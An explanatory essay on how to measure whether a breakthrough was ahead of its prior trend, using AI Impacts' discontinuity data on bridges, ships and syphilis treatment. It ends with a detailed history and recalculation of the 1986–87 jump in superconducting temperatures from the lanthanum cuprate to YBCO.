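# Breakthroughs in materials science and medicine measured against prior trends

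## What counts as a jump ahead of trend, and how it is measured in years

Histories of science and medicine often describe penicillin, the polio vaccine and high-temperature superconductors as leaps. These superconductors are ceramics that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures physicists had thought too warm for it. Each discovery came in a field that was already improving, so we can ask how far ahead of the earlier trend it was. Famous discoveries were not always far ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, has looked at two of the three. A superconductor discovered by physicists in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of its previous trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. Penicillin shows no clear jump on any of the four syphilis measures in AI Impacts' *Penicillin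 and historic syphilis trends* (2020), though the paper examines two of them only briefly.

Researchers at AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance suddenly, and as a baseline they checked how often other technologies had done so. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantively revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and syphilis deaths. The method works for any quantity with a dated history and measures a breakthrough as a number that others can recompute.

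### Years ahead of trend

The calculation needs a metric, meaning a quantity that people can track over time and by which they judge progress. For superlatives such as the tallest building, the data form a record series: the best value anyone had achieved by each date, which can stay level or improve but never fall back. The values before the event give the prior rate, the average yearly progress up to that point. The lead over the trend, in years, is then

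D = (new value − last value) / prior rate − years elapsed

where the elapsed years run from the last value to the new one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a made-up case. A technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace and took five, so the new value came 95 years early. One can get the same answer from the graph: the old trend would have reached 610 by then, the new value lies 190 above that, and 190 units at two a year is 95 years.

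Many technologies improve by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount. For those the same subtraction applies to logarithms:

D = ln(new value / last value) / g − years elapsed

Here g is the average yearly rise in the logarithm, which for slow growth is close to the percentage growth rate. The choice between the two forms can greatly change the measured lead. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet. The previous record, set in 1929, was 1,850 feet, and since 1826 the record had grown by about 12 feet a year. Measured against that straight-line trend, the bridge came a little over 130 years early. Measured against steady growth of about 1.1 per cent a year over the same period, it came 54 years early.

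AI Impacts' researchers chose the shape of each trend by eye. They expected a line or an exponential unless the data plainly followed something else, treated series that did not curve upward as linear, and leaned toward the exponential when in doubt. Ship size was one exception. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the fullest account of the results, puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's ships, which stand in for the missing earlier series, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

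The prior rate also depends on judgement. The researchers averaged the rate from the first to the last value of the period they considered the current trend, so if a series was flat until 1967 and then climbed, they would start from 1967. Because the formula divides by the prior rate, a very small rate inflates the result. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure, exceeding the previous one by about four metres. The formula counts those four metres as about 300 years of progress because the record had risen so slowly over the preceding millennia.

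The faster the prior trend, the larger a jump must be to put a technology a given number of years ahead. A technology that doubles every two years has to land 32 times above its trend to be ten years early, while one that grows by 1 per cent a year needs to be only about 10 per cent above. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noticed that rapid progress in the years just before famous inventions often removed most of the jump that AI Impacts had expected to measure. The laser of 1960 followed arc lamps and explosive flashes that had already increased light intensity steeply, and penicillin followed an earlier drug nicknamed "magic bullet". Korzekwa offers this as an impression from the case studies, and gives roughly even odds that at least one of the essay's claims is mostly wrong.

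### Thresholds and noise

AI Impacts reports a discontinuity when a new value is at least ten years ahead of the prior trend, and calls it large when the value is at least a hundred years ahead. Applying these thresholds alone would count a good deal of noise as discontinuities. For example, estimates of European book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, so a value a century ahead of the best guess is unremarkable.

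For that reason, Grace checked whether each new value lay clearly outside the plausible continuations of the old trend. Those that did are the robust discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, is one of them. The taller Meidum pyramid, built some forty years later, measures more than a thousand years ahead of trend but doesn't count, because after Djoser the trend in building heights was unclear.

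This is one person's eye, and where enough data exist there is a statistical alternative. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, moves by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks accumulate, so if each year's shock has a standard deviation of K, the total over τ years has a standard deviation of K√τ. A forecast will miss by about that much even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The forecast adds average past progress to the last value, as AI Impacts' baseline does. However, D divides a surprise by the drift, whereas the random-walk model allows us to compare it with the normal noise.

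A jump can be many years ahead of trend but only a few standard deviations from the forecast, or fewer. Suppose a technology improves by 1 per cent a year on average, with yearly shocks of about 10 per cent. An improvement of 16 per cent in a single year is 15 years ahead of trend and counts as a discontinuity. But it is only one and a half standard deviations above the forecast, and chance alone would produce a jump that large about once in 15 years.

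Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of their cost series, but these were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. Their series were short, often 15 or 20 values, so they had to pool all 53 to estimate the typical forecasting error. They also studied only unit costs, so one cannot simply apply their noise estimates to material properties or disease death rates, for which a judgement like Grace's is often the only measure available.

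### Jumps, trend breaks and catching up

A discontinuity belongs to one moment. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can come with a one-time jump or without one. Medical statisticians separate the two in a single equation when they judge an intervention by a series of outcomes before and after it. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* gives the model as

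expected outcome = β0 + β1·t + β2·X + β3·(t − t\*)·X

where t\* is the date of the intervention and X is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old trend has slope β1. The sudden change of level is β2, and the change of slope is β3. Setting X to zero throughout gives the course the outcome would have taken without the intervention. In a series with no noise, β2 divided by β1 is exactly the D of the earlier formula, so the years-ahead measure captures the change of level and leaves out the change of slope.

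The *Great Eastern* was close to a pure jump. It lost money for years, and apparently no one built a ship that was larger on most measures for forty years. Land speed records show nearly the reverse. AI Impacts found that the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but that no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series, because the new records came so close together.

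Sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincide with discontinuities. Grace found at least one such change in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If that holds generally, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come. But Grace calls this a quick observation, and some of the overlap must come from the way jumps are calculated, because a change of slope can register as a discontinuity when data are sparse. Suppose a metric that has gained one unit a year starts gaining 20. If records come once a year, the first one after the switch contains 20 years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a discontinuity of 19 years even though only the slope has changed. If records come monthly, the first one is less than two years ahead. AI Impacts also generally waits until the third value of a faster run before it adopts the new rate,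 so the early values after a change can continue to register as jumps.

Stagnation has the opposite effect, because the last term of the formula subtracts the elapsed years. If a metric that used to gain two units a year stands still for a century, and a discovery then adds 200 units at once, D is 100 − 100, or zero. The discovery has brought the metric to the level that anyone extrapolating from before the lull would have forecast for that date. The subtraction also keeps gaps in old records from counting as jumps. When nobody recorded the intermediate steps, the whole gain appears in the next recorded value, just as it would after a lull. The drawback is that a discovery gets no credit for ending a real stagnation, even if the field would otherwise have stayed stuck.

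### How often large jumps occur

Across its 38 trends AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those go back to ten events, since one event can show up in several metrics. Besides the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor of 1987, they are:

- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
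- the Paris Gun of 1918, a German cannon that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the first nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957

Most of this is engineering. No medical advance appears, but syphilis was the only disease in the study, so the absence is weak evidence about medicine as a whole.

On average, 14 per cent of a trend's total progress came from large robust discontinuities. In trends that had at least one, the average was 38 per cent, so most progress still came from smaller or less clear-cut steps.

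These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then pursued those that seemed promising and had available data. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts regards that share as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. The data are also rough, so Grace would not be surprised if closer work changed the list of ten by one or two events, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

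*A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tried to use a less slanted sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had no special interest in jumps. After some quick reading on each, its author judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. If a third of those would survive AI Impacts' stricter test, which is a guess, four in 50 remain, or 8 per cent. The guess has slight support from AI Impacts' earlier work, which had examined eight of the technologies and confirmed a discontinuity in three. A technology is a looser unit than a trend in one metric, so 8 per cent and 32 per cent are not strictly comparable.

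One reader of the essay objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and variables, anyone can find a graph on which a revolution looks smooth. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to react to it. The years-ahead measure doesn't resolve this objection by itself, because it doesn't specify which metric to use.

### From a laboratory property to a population

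The candidate metrics for a discovery in materials or medicine can be ordered by their distance from the laboratory. The closest are properties of a material or device, such as the temperature below which a material superconducts, the strength of a magnet, or the share of sunlight that a solar cell turns into electricity. For a drug, the first metric is the cure rate, the share of treated patients who meet a stated test of cure. The next metrics describe the disease across a population, through its incidence (new cases per head in a given period) and its mortality rate (deaths per head). The furthest from the laboratory are deaths from all causes and life expectancy at birth, which is the average length of life if a given year's death rates at each age stayed the same.

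The same breakthrough can be far ahead of trend on one measure and barely ahead on another. For example, a drug might cut deaths from a disease by 90 per cent within a year, when those deaths had been falling by 3 per cent a year. On the disease's own mortality rate, the drug is about 75 years ahead of trend. If the disease caused 2 per cent of all deaths, the drug lowers the mortality rate from all causes by 1.8 per cent. If that rate had been falling by 1 per cent a year, the drug is less than one year ahead of trend on all-cause mortality.

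The last metric in the chain is the number of new drugs that each dollar of research yields. It can fall for decades even while every new drug is better than the one it replaces.

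## Choosing a measure for a discovery

When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, engineers had been setting new records for the longest span for more than a century. An engineering improvement usually comes with a metric because somebody set out to improve a known quantity. A discovery may concern something that nobody was measuring. In 1911 physicists found that mercury lost all electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. Mercury was the first known superconductor, so it began the series of superconducting temperatures and couldn't be ahead of it. AI Impacts calculates a lead only where a series has at least two earlier values, so it gives the discovery of superconductivity no score. It gives the ceramic superconductor of 1987 a lead of 140 years.

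If a discovery's most direct measure has no earlier data, researchers can use a broader quantity with a longer history. For superconductivity, this could be the lowest electrical resistance of any metal. The fall to zero resistance is infinitely far ahead of trend on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it can be no larger than the small resistance that very cold metals still had. The lead over the trend is therefore undefined on the direct measure, and infinite or possibly tiny on the broader one, depending on the scale.

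Many discoveries don't change any such quantity. Grace glanced through a list of major scientific advances and guessed that about 70 in the twentieth century were comparable to high-temperature superconductivity. Probably far fewer gave people a new capability right away, as a better understanding of pulsars, for example, does not.

### One invention, many metrics

Even a machine with an obvious purpose can be measured in many ways. A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds, and AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a better one might change. Four concern output: the cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton users clean per day, that daily amount per worker, and the amount per worker adjusted for the quality of the cotton and workers. The others are the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, injuries to workers, the prevalence of gins, and the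 value of cotton. Even these metrics are not fully specific, since the measurement also depends on which historical reports a researcher can find.

Eli Whitney's 1793 gin is reputed to have transformed the American cotton industry. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts it 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds cleaned per person per day. That metric ignores the price of the machine, the skill it demanded, any animal or water power it used, and the damage it did to the fibre. The researchers would have preferred to measure the cost of a dollar's worth of cotton, which is closer to what people were trying to improve, but they had no clear data for it and only tentatively doubted that there was a large jump. US cotton production was already rising fast before 1793 and continued on a similar path.

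Production also depends on how many growers buy the machine. Most plantations apparently had one of the new gins within five years, yet the older foot-powered gin remained in use into the 1860s. Any medical statistic for a whole population likewise depends on how many patients get the treatment. Suppose deaths from a disease have been falling by 3 per cent a year, and a new drug cuts deaths among those who take it by 60 per cent. If every patient gets the drug within a year, and nothing else changes, the mortality rate reaches its new level 29 years earlier than it would have on the old trend. If the drug instead reaches another tenth of the patients each year, the rate gains less than four years on the old trend in any single year, even though the drug is equally effective.

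A researcher who already knows the results can also pick whichever metric jumped. If each of eight independent metrics had a one in ten chance of showing a discontinuity for reasons unconnected with the invention, at least one would show one 57 per cent of the time. Metrics for one invention tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above one in ten.

AI Impacts tried to limit this by choosing measures "of natural interest" for which data existed. It excluded metrics designed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time the household found a cheap supplier. It also excluded things nobody cares about, such as live fish in Times Square, and near-copies of metrics already known to jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the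 bomb almost certainly jumps too.

### Conditions that decide what counts

Some series count a value only if a different quantity meets a condition. Aircraft grew steadily faster from 1903, but none could enter the record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until it could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, at 30 miles per hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners if it had had the range. The bomber that made the crossing in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military load across the ocean, a jump that included sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft.

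Such jumps can be predictable. An unpowered missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have forecast that the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would jump once rockets went that fast.

A condition of the measure, such as message length, can also determine whether there was any progress. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. AI Impacts measured the time to send a 140-character message, and on that metric the cable was about two thousand years ahead of the prior trend. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

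In materials science the condition is often the size of the sample or the pressure on it, since some superconductors work only under very high pressure. In medicine it is usually the patient group. A drug might cure 90 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, it would cure 65 per cent of patients. If the next trial enrolled four mild cases for every severe one, the cure rate would rise to 80 per cent with the same drug.

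### Ceilings and scales

A cure rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so later drugs have less room to raise it. In an invented example, three successive drugs cure 60, 90 and 99 per cent of patients. The gains shrink from 30 percentage points to 9, but the failure rate falls from 40 per cent to 10 and then to 1, a fourfold reduction followed by a tenfold one.

The third drug's lead over the prior trend depends on the scale. If the second drug came 20 years after the first, and the third five years after that, the prior rate is 1.5 percentage points a year. The third drug's nine-point gain equals six years of progress at that rate, so it is one year ahead of trend. On the logarithm of the failure rate, it is 28 years ahead. No drug could have been ten years ahead on the percentage-point scale, because even a perfect cure would have added only ten points, or less than seven years of progress.

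The logarithmic scale has the opposite weakness, because when there are few failures, one more or less can change the result substantially. If the third drug's trial had 100 patients, one of them was not cured. With two failures the lead would have been 18 years instead of 28, and with none it would have been infinite. Neither scale is right in general. Percentage points suit a health service that wants to know how many more of its patients will recover, while ratios better suit a doctor weighing the risk that treatment fails.

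One safeguard is to measure a discovery on several scales. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, a neural network that sharply cut the errors in an image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, though that trend covered only two years.

### Why records move in steps

A record series climbs in steps even when nobody is getting better at anything. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, gives the argument in terms of sticks. If someone lays out n sticks in random order, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the last one is the longest with probability 1/n. In the same way, if only luck separates one attempt from another, the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. This holds for any continuous distribution of results. The expected number of records in n attempts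 is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

For 100 attempts, the expected number of records is about five, including the first attempt, which is automatically a record. Raising the expected number to ten would take about 12,000 attempts. Long plateaus are also normal. The best of 100 attempts is as likely to fall in the first fifty as in the second, so half the time the second fifty produce no record.

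Luck can also produce what looks like a discontinuity. Suppose a laboratory tests one material a year, and the results follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Over a century, the best result so far will rise on average from 1 to about 5.2, or about 0.04 a year. Each new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was, and at that rate a rise of 1 takes about 24 years. If a typical new record arrives only five years after the last, it will be about 19 years ahead of trend, even though the laboratory has not improved.

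Real fields improve, and they set records more often than independent draws from a fixed distribution would. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared 171 series from sport, games, biology and technology, and found that this model matched almost none of them. The sample favoured that result because it included only series with at least ten records. Even within this sample, records improved fastest in technology, the only domain where improvement tended to speed up.

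*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses data on failed attempts as well as records. The data cover nine domains and include 38,576 entries for critical temperature, the temperature below which a material superconducts, sorted into 33 chemical families. In every domain, records accumulated faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number itself. Records also came in bursts. If they were pure luck, a recent record would not change the chance of another, but in these data a field that had gone a long time without a record was likely to wait a long time for the next.

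Yin and Wang can reproduce these patterns with a model that has two kinds of attempt. Some attempts draw new random values for every component of a solution. The rest take the best existing solution and vary one component until it improves, then move on to the next. After each success, the next component is easy to improve, so records cluster.

If plateaus and bursts are normal for the field, the years-ahead calculation can make an ordinary burst look exceptional, because a prior rate taken from a long plateau puts the burst's first records far ahead of trend. The study's three patterns describe when records fall, not how big they are, so we can't use them to estimate how often to expect a jump as large as the one in 1987. The study also counts attempts instead of years, and the number of attempts per year can change. If researchers screen exponentially more candidates each year, records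 can keep coming at a steady pace without any improvement in the typical candidate.

### Which kinds of metric jump most

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in two ways. One was by what the metric describes: a basic physical quantity ("technical"), a usable good or service ("product"), an industry, or society at large. The other was by how close it comes to the point of the activity. A feature is desirable but far from the whole purpose, as with ship size. A performance proxy roughly tracks the purpose, and a value proxy also allows for costs. AI Impacts reports these counts, which include discontinuities that Grace did not judge robust:

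| Type of metric | Examples | Trends | Discontinuities | Per trend | Large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | ship size, building height | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | light intensity, particle energy | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | syphilis deaths, book prices | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

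Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. One possible reason is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, for example, reached a record altitude but had a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. Grace suspects that altitude records came more from shifts in demand than from technical progress, and leaves open whether jumps happen easily in trends that people don't care much about.

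These groups are small, and the trends within them overlap. Four of the product features measure structure height, with five to eight discontinuities each, and two measure Royal Navy ship size, with 17 between them. Those six trends account for at least half of the 73 discontinuities. The 17 in ship size disappear if one expects ship size to follow a hyperbola. People may also notice jumps in the size of objects more readily than other jumps, and so suggest them more often.

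The eight technical trends are the closest to materials science. Grace would have expected basic physical quantities to be jumpier than metrics that depend on many parts working together, but these trends were not especially jumpy. Superconducting temperature accounts for four of their eight discontinuities, and three trends for particle accelerators have none. Medicine contributes only the syphilis metrics. There were only three value proxies. None showed a discontinuity, but they were so hard to measure that the researchers could easily have missed some. So the table gives fair grounds to doubt a reported jump in a product feature, but almost no guidance on how often cures or death rates jump.

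### Is the choice of metric too free?

In the discussion of Korzekwa's essay on major inventions, one critic also objected that people can always find a smooth graph in hindsight, and argued that anyone can draw any conclusion from history by choosing the technology, the period and the metric. Nuclear weapons look continuous with ordinary bombs in explosive yield per dollar, but they mattered strategically because they released about a million times more energy per unit of weight. On this view, the claim that every invention was gradual on some metric is true but worthless, since no evidence could contradict it.

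The critic is right about claims that some metric or other jumped or stayed smooth. But limiting researchers to metrics people already cared about does constrain the answer. AI Impacts' researchers were looking for jumps, yet found none in 18 of their 38 trends. They tried four metrics for penicillin and syphilis without finding a clear discontinuity, and could have found one if the choice were as free as the critic suggests. The rule doesn't always produce a single answer, though. Energy per weight and cost per explosion were both reasonable metrics for a bomb. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the prior trend by energy per weight, and not clearly ahead by cost per explosion. When reasonable metrics disagree like this, each gets a separate answer. Grace also prefers to count events instead of trends, because one can define any number of similar trends around a single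 event.

A critic would set trends aside and look at the underlying physics. This works when the theory is complete enough. Early measurements of atomic masses, for example, would have shown how much energy fission could release, which no graph of conventional explosives could have shown. But the same approach would have misled people about superconductivity, because physicists took the accepted theory to rule it out above about 30 K, and the 1987 material superconducts at over 90 K.

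### Tests for a metric

Before believing a reported jump, one can check the following:

- People were recording the quantity, or working to improve it, before the discovery.
- The earlier values are numerous enough to show the usual scatter. Two of Whitney's predecessors, from 1747 and 1788, each come out more than a thousand years ahead of trend, quite possibly because earlier records are missing.
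- The prior rate is not close to zero, as it would be for a death rate that had barely moved before a new drug.
- The same entry conditions applied before and after, or the jump survives when one redraws the series under a single set of conditions.
- The jump appears on both ordinary and logarithmic scales, or there is a reason for preferring one that doesn't depend on the result. For cure rates, this means counting failures as well as cures.
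- The number of attempts did not rise sharply at the same time.
- For a metric that covers a whole population, figures exist for how many people received the treatment in each year.
- Whoever reports the jump also names the metrics they tried that showed none.

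## The 1986–87 jump in superconducting temperature

Below its critical temperature, Tc, a superconductor has no electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). Ordinary metals superconduct because their electrons travel in pairs. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly inward, the distortion attracts a second electron, and the resulting pair moves through the metal without losing energy. Heat breaks the pairs apart. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published this explanation, known as the BCS theory, in 1957.

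Tc matters in practice because a superconductor works only when it is kept below that temperature. Liquid helium boils at 4.2 K, hydrogen at about 20 K, neon at 27 K and nitrogen at 77 K. Helium is rare and expensive, and it absorbs little heat as it boils. The other liquids are much cheaper and absorb up to a hundred times as much heat, according to *High-temperature superconductivity* (Müller and Bednorz, 1987). A rise in Tc therefore matters to users mainly when it passes one of these boiling points. A material with a Tc of 70 K, for example, still can't run in ordinary liquid nitrogen.

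### The record from 1911 to 1973

The record for superconducting temperature began at 4.2 K with mercury in 1911. Niobium nitride reached about 16 K in 1941, which AI Impacts puts 14 years ahead of the trend. A compound of vanadium and silicon reached 17 K in 1952, niobium-tin reached 18 K soon afterwards, and a mixture of niobium, aluminium and germanium later reached just under 21 K. In 1973 niobium-germanium (Nb3Ge) reached 22.3 K. Cohn (1973), in *Record superconductor at 22.3 K*, thought it most significant that this was more than two degrees above the boiling point of hydrogen. Physicists soon raised the record to about 23.2 K, where it stayed for 13 years.

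From 1911 to 1973 the record rose by 19 K, an average of 0.31 K a year. The rise slowed from 0.39 K a year before 1941 to a little over 0.2 K a year afterwards. In 1987 Müller and Bednorz, who discovered the ceramic superconductors, drew a straight line through these records and wrote that "one could expect to reach 30 K in 1990". Their estimate was slightly high. At the average rate from 1911 to 1973, the record would have reached 28 K in 1990 and 30 K in about 1995.

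### The supposed limit near 30 K

Many physicists doubted that the record would go even that far. AI Impacts takes the limit of about 30 K from a University of Cambridge teaching page, which attributes it to the BCS theory. But the theory's formula has no such number in it:

Tc = 1.14 Θ exp(−1/NV)

Here Θ, the Debye temperature, reflects how fast the atoms can vibrate, N is the density of electron states available for pairing, and V is the strength of the attraction between electrons. In theory, raising any of the three raises Tc. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015) explains that in real materials the three are not independent. Atoms in a hard material vibrate fast, but the attraction tends to be weak. A larger N or V can make the crystal unstable, so that it changes structure or stops superconducting.

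The physicist William McMillan extended the theory of superconductivity to stronger attraction between electrons and predicted a maximum superconducting temperature of 30 to 40 K. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces this figure to how strongly electrons and atoms interacted in the materials McMillan had studied. The limit therefore applied to materials like those already known.

In 1972, Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson tried to find a limit on Tc from general principles. *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature* distinguishes three arguments in their paper. One assumes that a stable material must have a positive static dielectric function, which describes its response to a steady electric field, and gives a maximum of about 10 K. Niobium nitride had passed that three decades earlier. The model treated the electrons as a uniform gas. Cohen and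 Anderson discussed the unevenness of real crystals but didn't say how high Tc could go once they allowed for it.

Other theorists, including Vitaly Ginzburg, immediately criticized the paper. Cohen later accepted the criticism, but Anderson never did. The paper's conclusion spread anyway, and by 1986 physicists commonly believed that the usual mechanism could not produce superconductivity above 30 to 40 K (Sadovskii, 2025, *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*).

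Experiments seemed to support the same conclusion. Norman and Pépin recall in *The Electronic Nature of High Temperature Cuprate Superconductors* that the best superconductors of the time were already close to changing their crystal structure, so physicists expected that change to happen before Tc rose much further. Paul Chu, a physicist at the University of Houston, was less convinced. His group had used high pressure to bring such crystals to the point of instability and found that this changed Tc by no more than a few tenths of a degree.

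In the 2026 conference abstract *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS*, Chu overstated the case when he described the later discovery of superconductivity at 93 K as coming "against all theoretical predictions". In 1964 Ginzburg and William Little had each proposed other ways to pair electrons that might work at far higher temperatures. A calculation for metallic hydrogen had also made Müller aware that superconductivity near 100 K might be possible. In April 1987 *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, a news report from the American Institute of Physics, reported that theorists still disagreed about whether the superconducting temperature had an upper limit and, if so, where it lay.

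The 30 K limit was thus a common expectation about one pairing mechanism. The new ceramics did not strictly refute it, because their electrons probably pair in some other way. Sadovskii argues that the limit was refuted by the hydrogen compounds that superconduct at around 200 K under extreme pressure, since these do rely on the usual mechanism.

### From metals to oxides

Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz worked at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, which had studied oxides for two decades. The record temperature had not risen since 1973, and they concluded that compounds such as niobium-germanium could not be improved much further. Oxides were unlikely candidates because most are insulators, but two oxides discovered in the 1970s superconducted at 13 K with only about a tenth as many mobile electrons as a typical metal. The BCS formula implied that the attraction between those electrons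 was unusually strong. Müller and Bednorz expected it to be stronger still in oxides of nickel or copper, whose ions can distort the arrangement of oxygen atoms around them.

Bednorz and Müller began in the summer of 1983 with an oxide of lanthanum and nickel, and for more than two years found no superconductivity. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they trace the turning point to late 1985, when Bednorz read a French study of an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper for use in catalysis. He prepared samples within a day but put off measuring them because of a visit by IBM's research director and then a long holiday. In mid-January 1986 the resistance of one sample suddenly fell by half at 11 K. Two weeks of varying the composition and heat treatment raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K.

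They were also lucky. The French compound they were trying to reproduce would not have superconducted, but their method of preparation instead produced a mixture containing another compound that did.

The paper came out in September 1986 and at first attracted little attention. Physicists had seen many false alarms, the title claimed only "possible" superconductivity, and the paper included no magnetic measurements. The resistance reached zero only at around 10 K (Europhysics News, 1988). Bednorz and Müller then detected the Meissner effect, but audiences remained sceptical. In late November the two read in a Japanese newspaper that a group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed their result. On 4 December Chu and Koichi Kitazawa, a member of the Tokyo group, both reported confirmations at a conference in Boston.

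By the end of December three groups had replaced barium with strontium and reached about 40 K. Chu's group put the original material under a pressure of a little over 1 GPa and reached 52 K. Its Tc rose with pressure more than ten times as fast as that of the older metallic superconductors. This suggested to Chu that smaller atoms might squeeze the crystal from within. One proposed substitution was yttrium for lanthanum.

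On 29 January 1987 Maw-Kuen Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, a former student of Chu's, telephoned to say that an yttrium sample appeared to superconduct above 77 K. The Houston group measured it the next day and found loss of resistance and the Meissner effect at about 93 K. The superconducting part turned out to be YBa2Cu3O7, or YBCO. Its crystal structure differs from that of the lanthanum compound, so the yttrium had not simply compressed the old material. Other groups reproduced the result within days of learning the recipe.

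The lanthanum compound and YBCO are both cuprates, or copper-oxide ceramics, as were the next materials to take the record. On 22 January 1988, a Japanese newspaper reported that a bismuth compound superconducted at up to 105 K. A thallium compound reached 120 K in February, and a purer sample reached 125 K later that year. A mercury compound reached about 133 K five years later, in April 1993.

### Recalculating the jumps

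AI Impacts' introduction dates YBCO to 1986, which is the year of the lanthanum compound. Its table has the correct year, 1987, so the mistake doesn't affect the calculation. The prior rate was 0.306 K a year up to 1973 and 0.411 K a year up to 1986, which gives:

Lanthanum compound: (35 − 23.2) / 0.306 − 13 ≈ 26 years

YBCO: (93 − 35) / 0.411 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The date matters for the bismuth compound. AI Impacts puts it in 1987 and finds a lead of 10 years, by dividing the 12 K gain by 1.17 K a year and assuming no time had passed since YBCO. The correct year is 1988. French and Japanese groups had reported a related bismuth compound in the summer of 1987, but it superconducted only at 8 K. With the 1988 date, the lead of the 105 K compound falls to 9.3 years and no longer counts as a discontinuity. Physicists later measured 110 K in a purer form of the compound, which would give a lead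 of nearly 14 years, enough to count as one.

It also depends on ignoring the record's recent rapid rise. If someone in early 1988 had taken the 58 K gained over the previous year as the new annual rate, the bismuth compound would have been almost a year late. The thallium compound, at 125 K, would be 15 years ahead on the long-run average, but AI Impacts doesn't list it, presumably because its analysis had switched to a faster rate by that point in the record.

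The shape of the trend matters more than any of these dates. The table gives the lead in years for a straight line and for steady percentage growth, with the trend starting either from mercury in 1911 or from niobium nitride in 1941:

| Compound | Tc | Straight line from 1911 | Exponential from 1911 | Straight line from 1941 | Exponential from 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum, 1986 | 35 K | 26 | 2 | 39 | 22 |
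| YBCO, 1987 | 93 K | 140 | 34 | 136 | 55 |
| Bismuth, 1988 | 105 K | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

YBCO is a discontinuity against every trend in the table, but a large one only against a linear trend. The lanthanum compound is a less certain case. It arrived about when expected on an exponential trend from 1911, since steady growth of 2.8 per cent a year would have brought the record to 33 K by 1986.

The straight line is the better choice under AI Impacts' rule, because this series was flattening. The record grew by about 4.5 per cent a year before 1941 but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1941 to 1973, so the exponential from 1911 relies on fast early growth that had long since ended. One physical argument supports the logarithmic scale, since in the BCS formula a small change in the attraction between electrons multiplies Tc instead of adding to it, but this applies more to the older metals than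 to the cuprates. YBCO was certainly decades ahead of trend, and more than a century ahead on the straight line, which is the more natural reading of the data.

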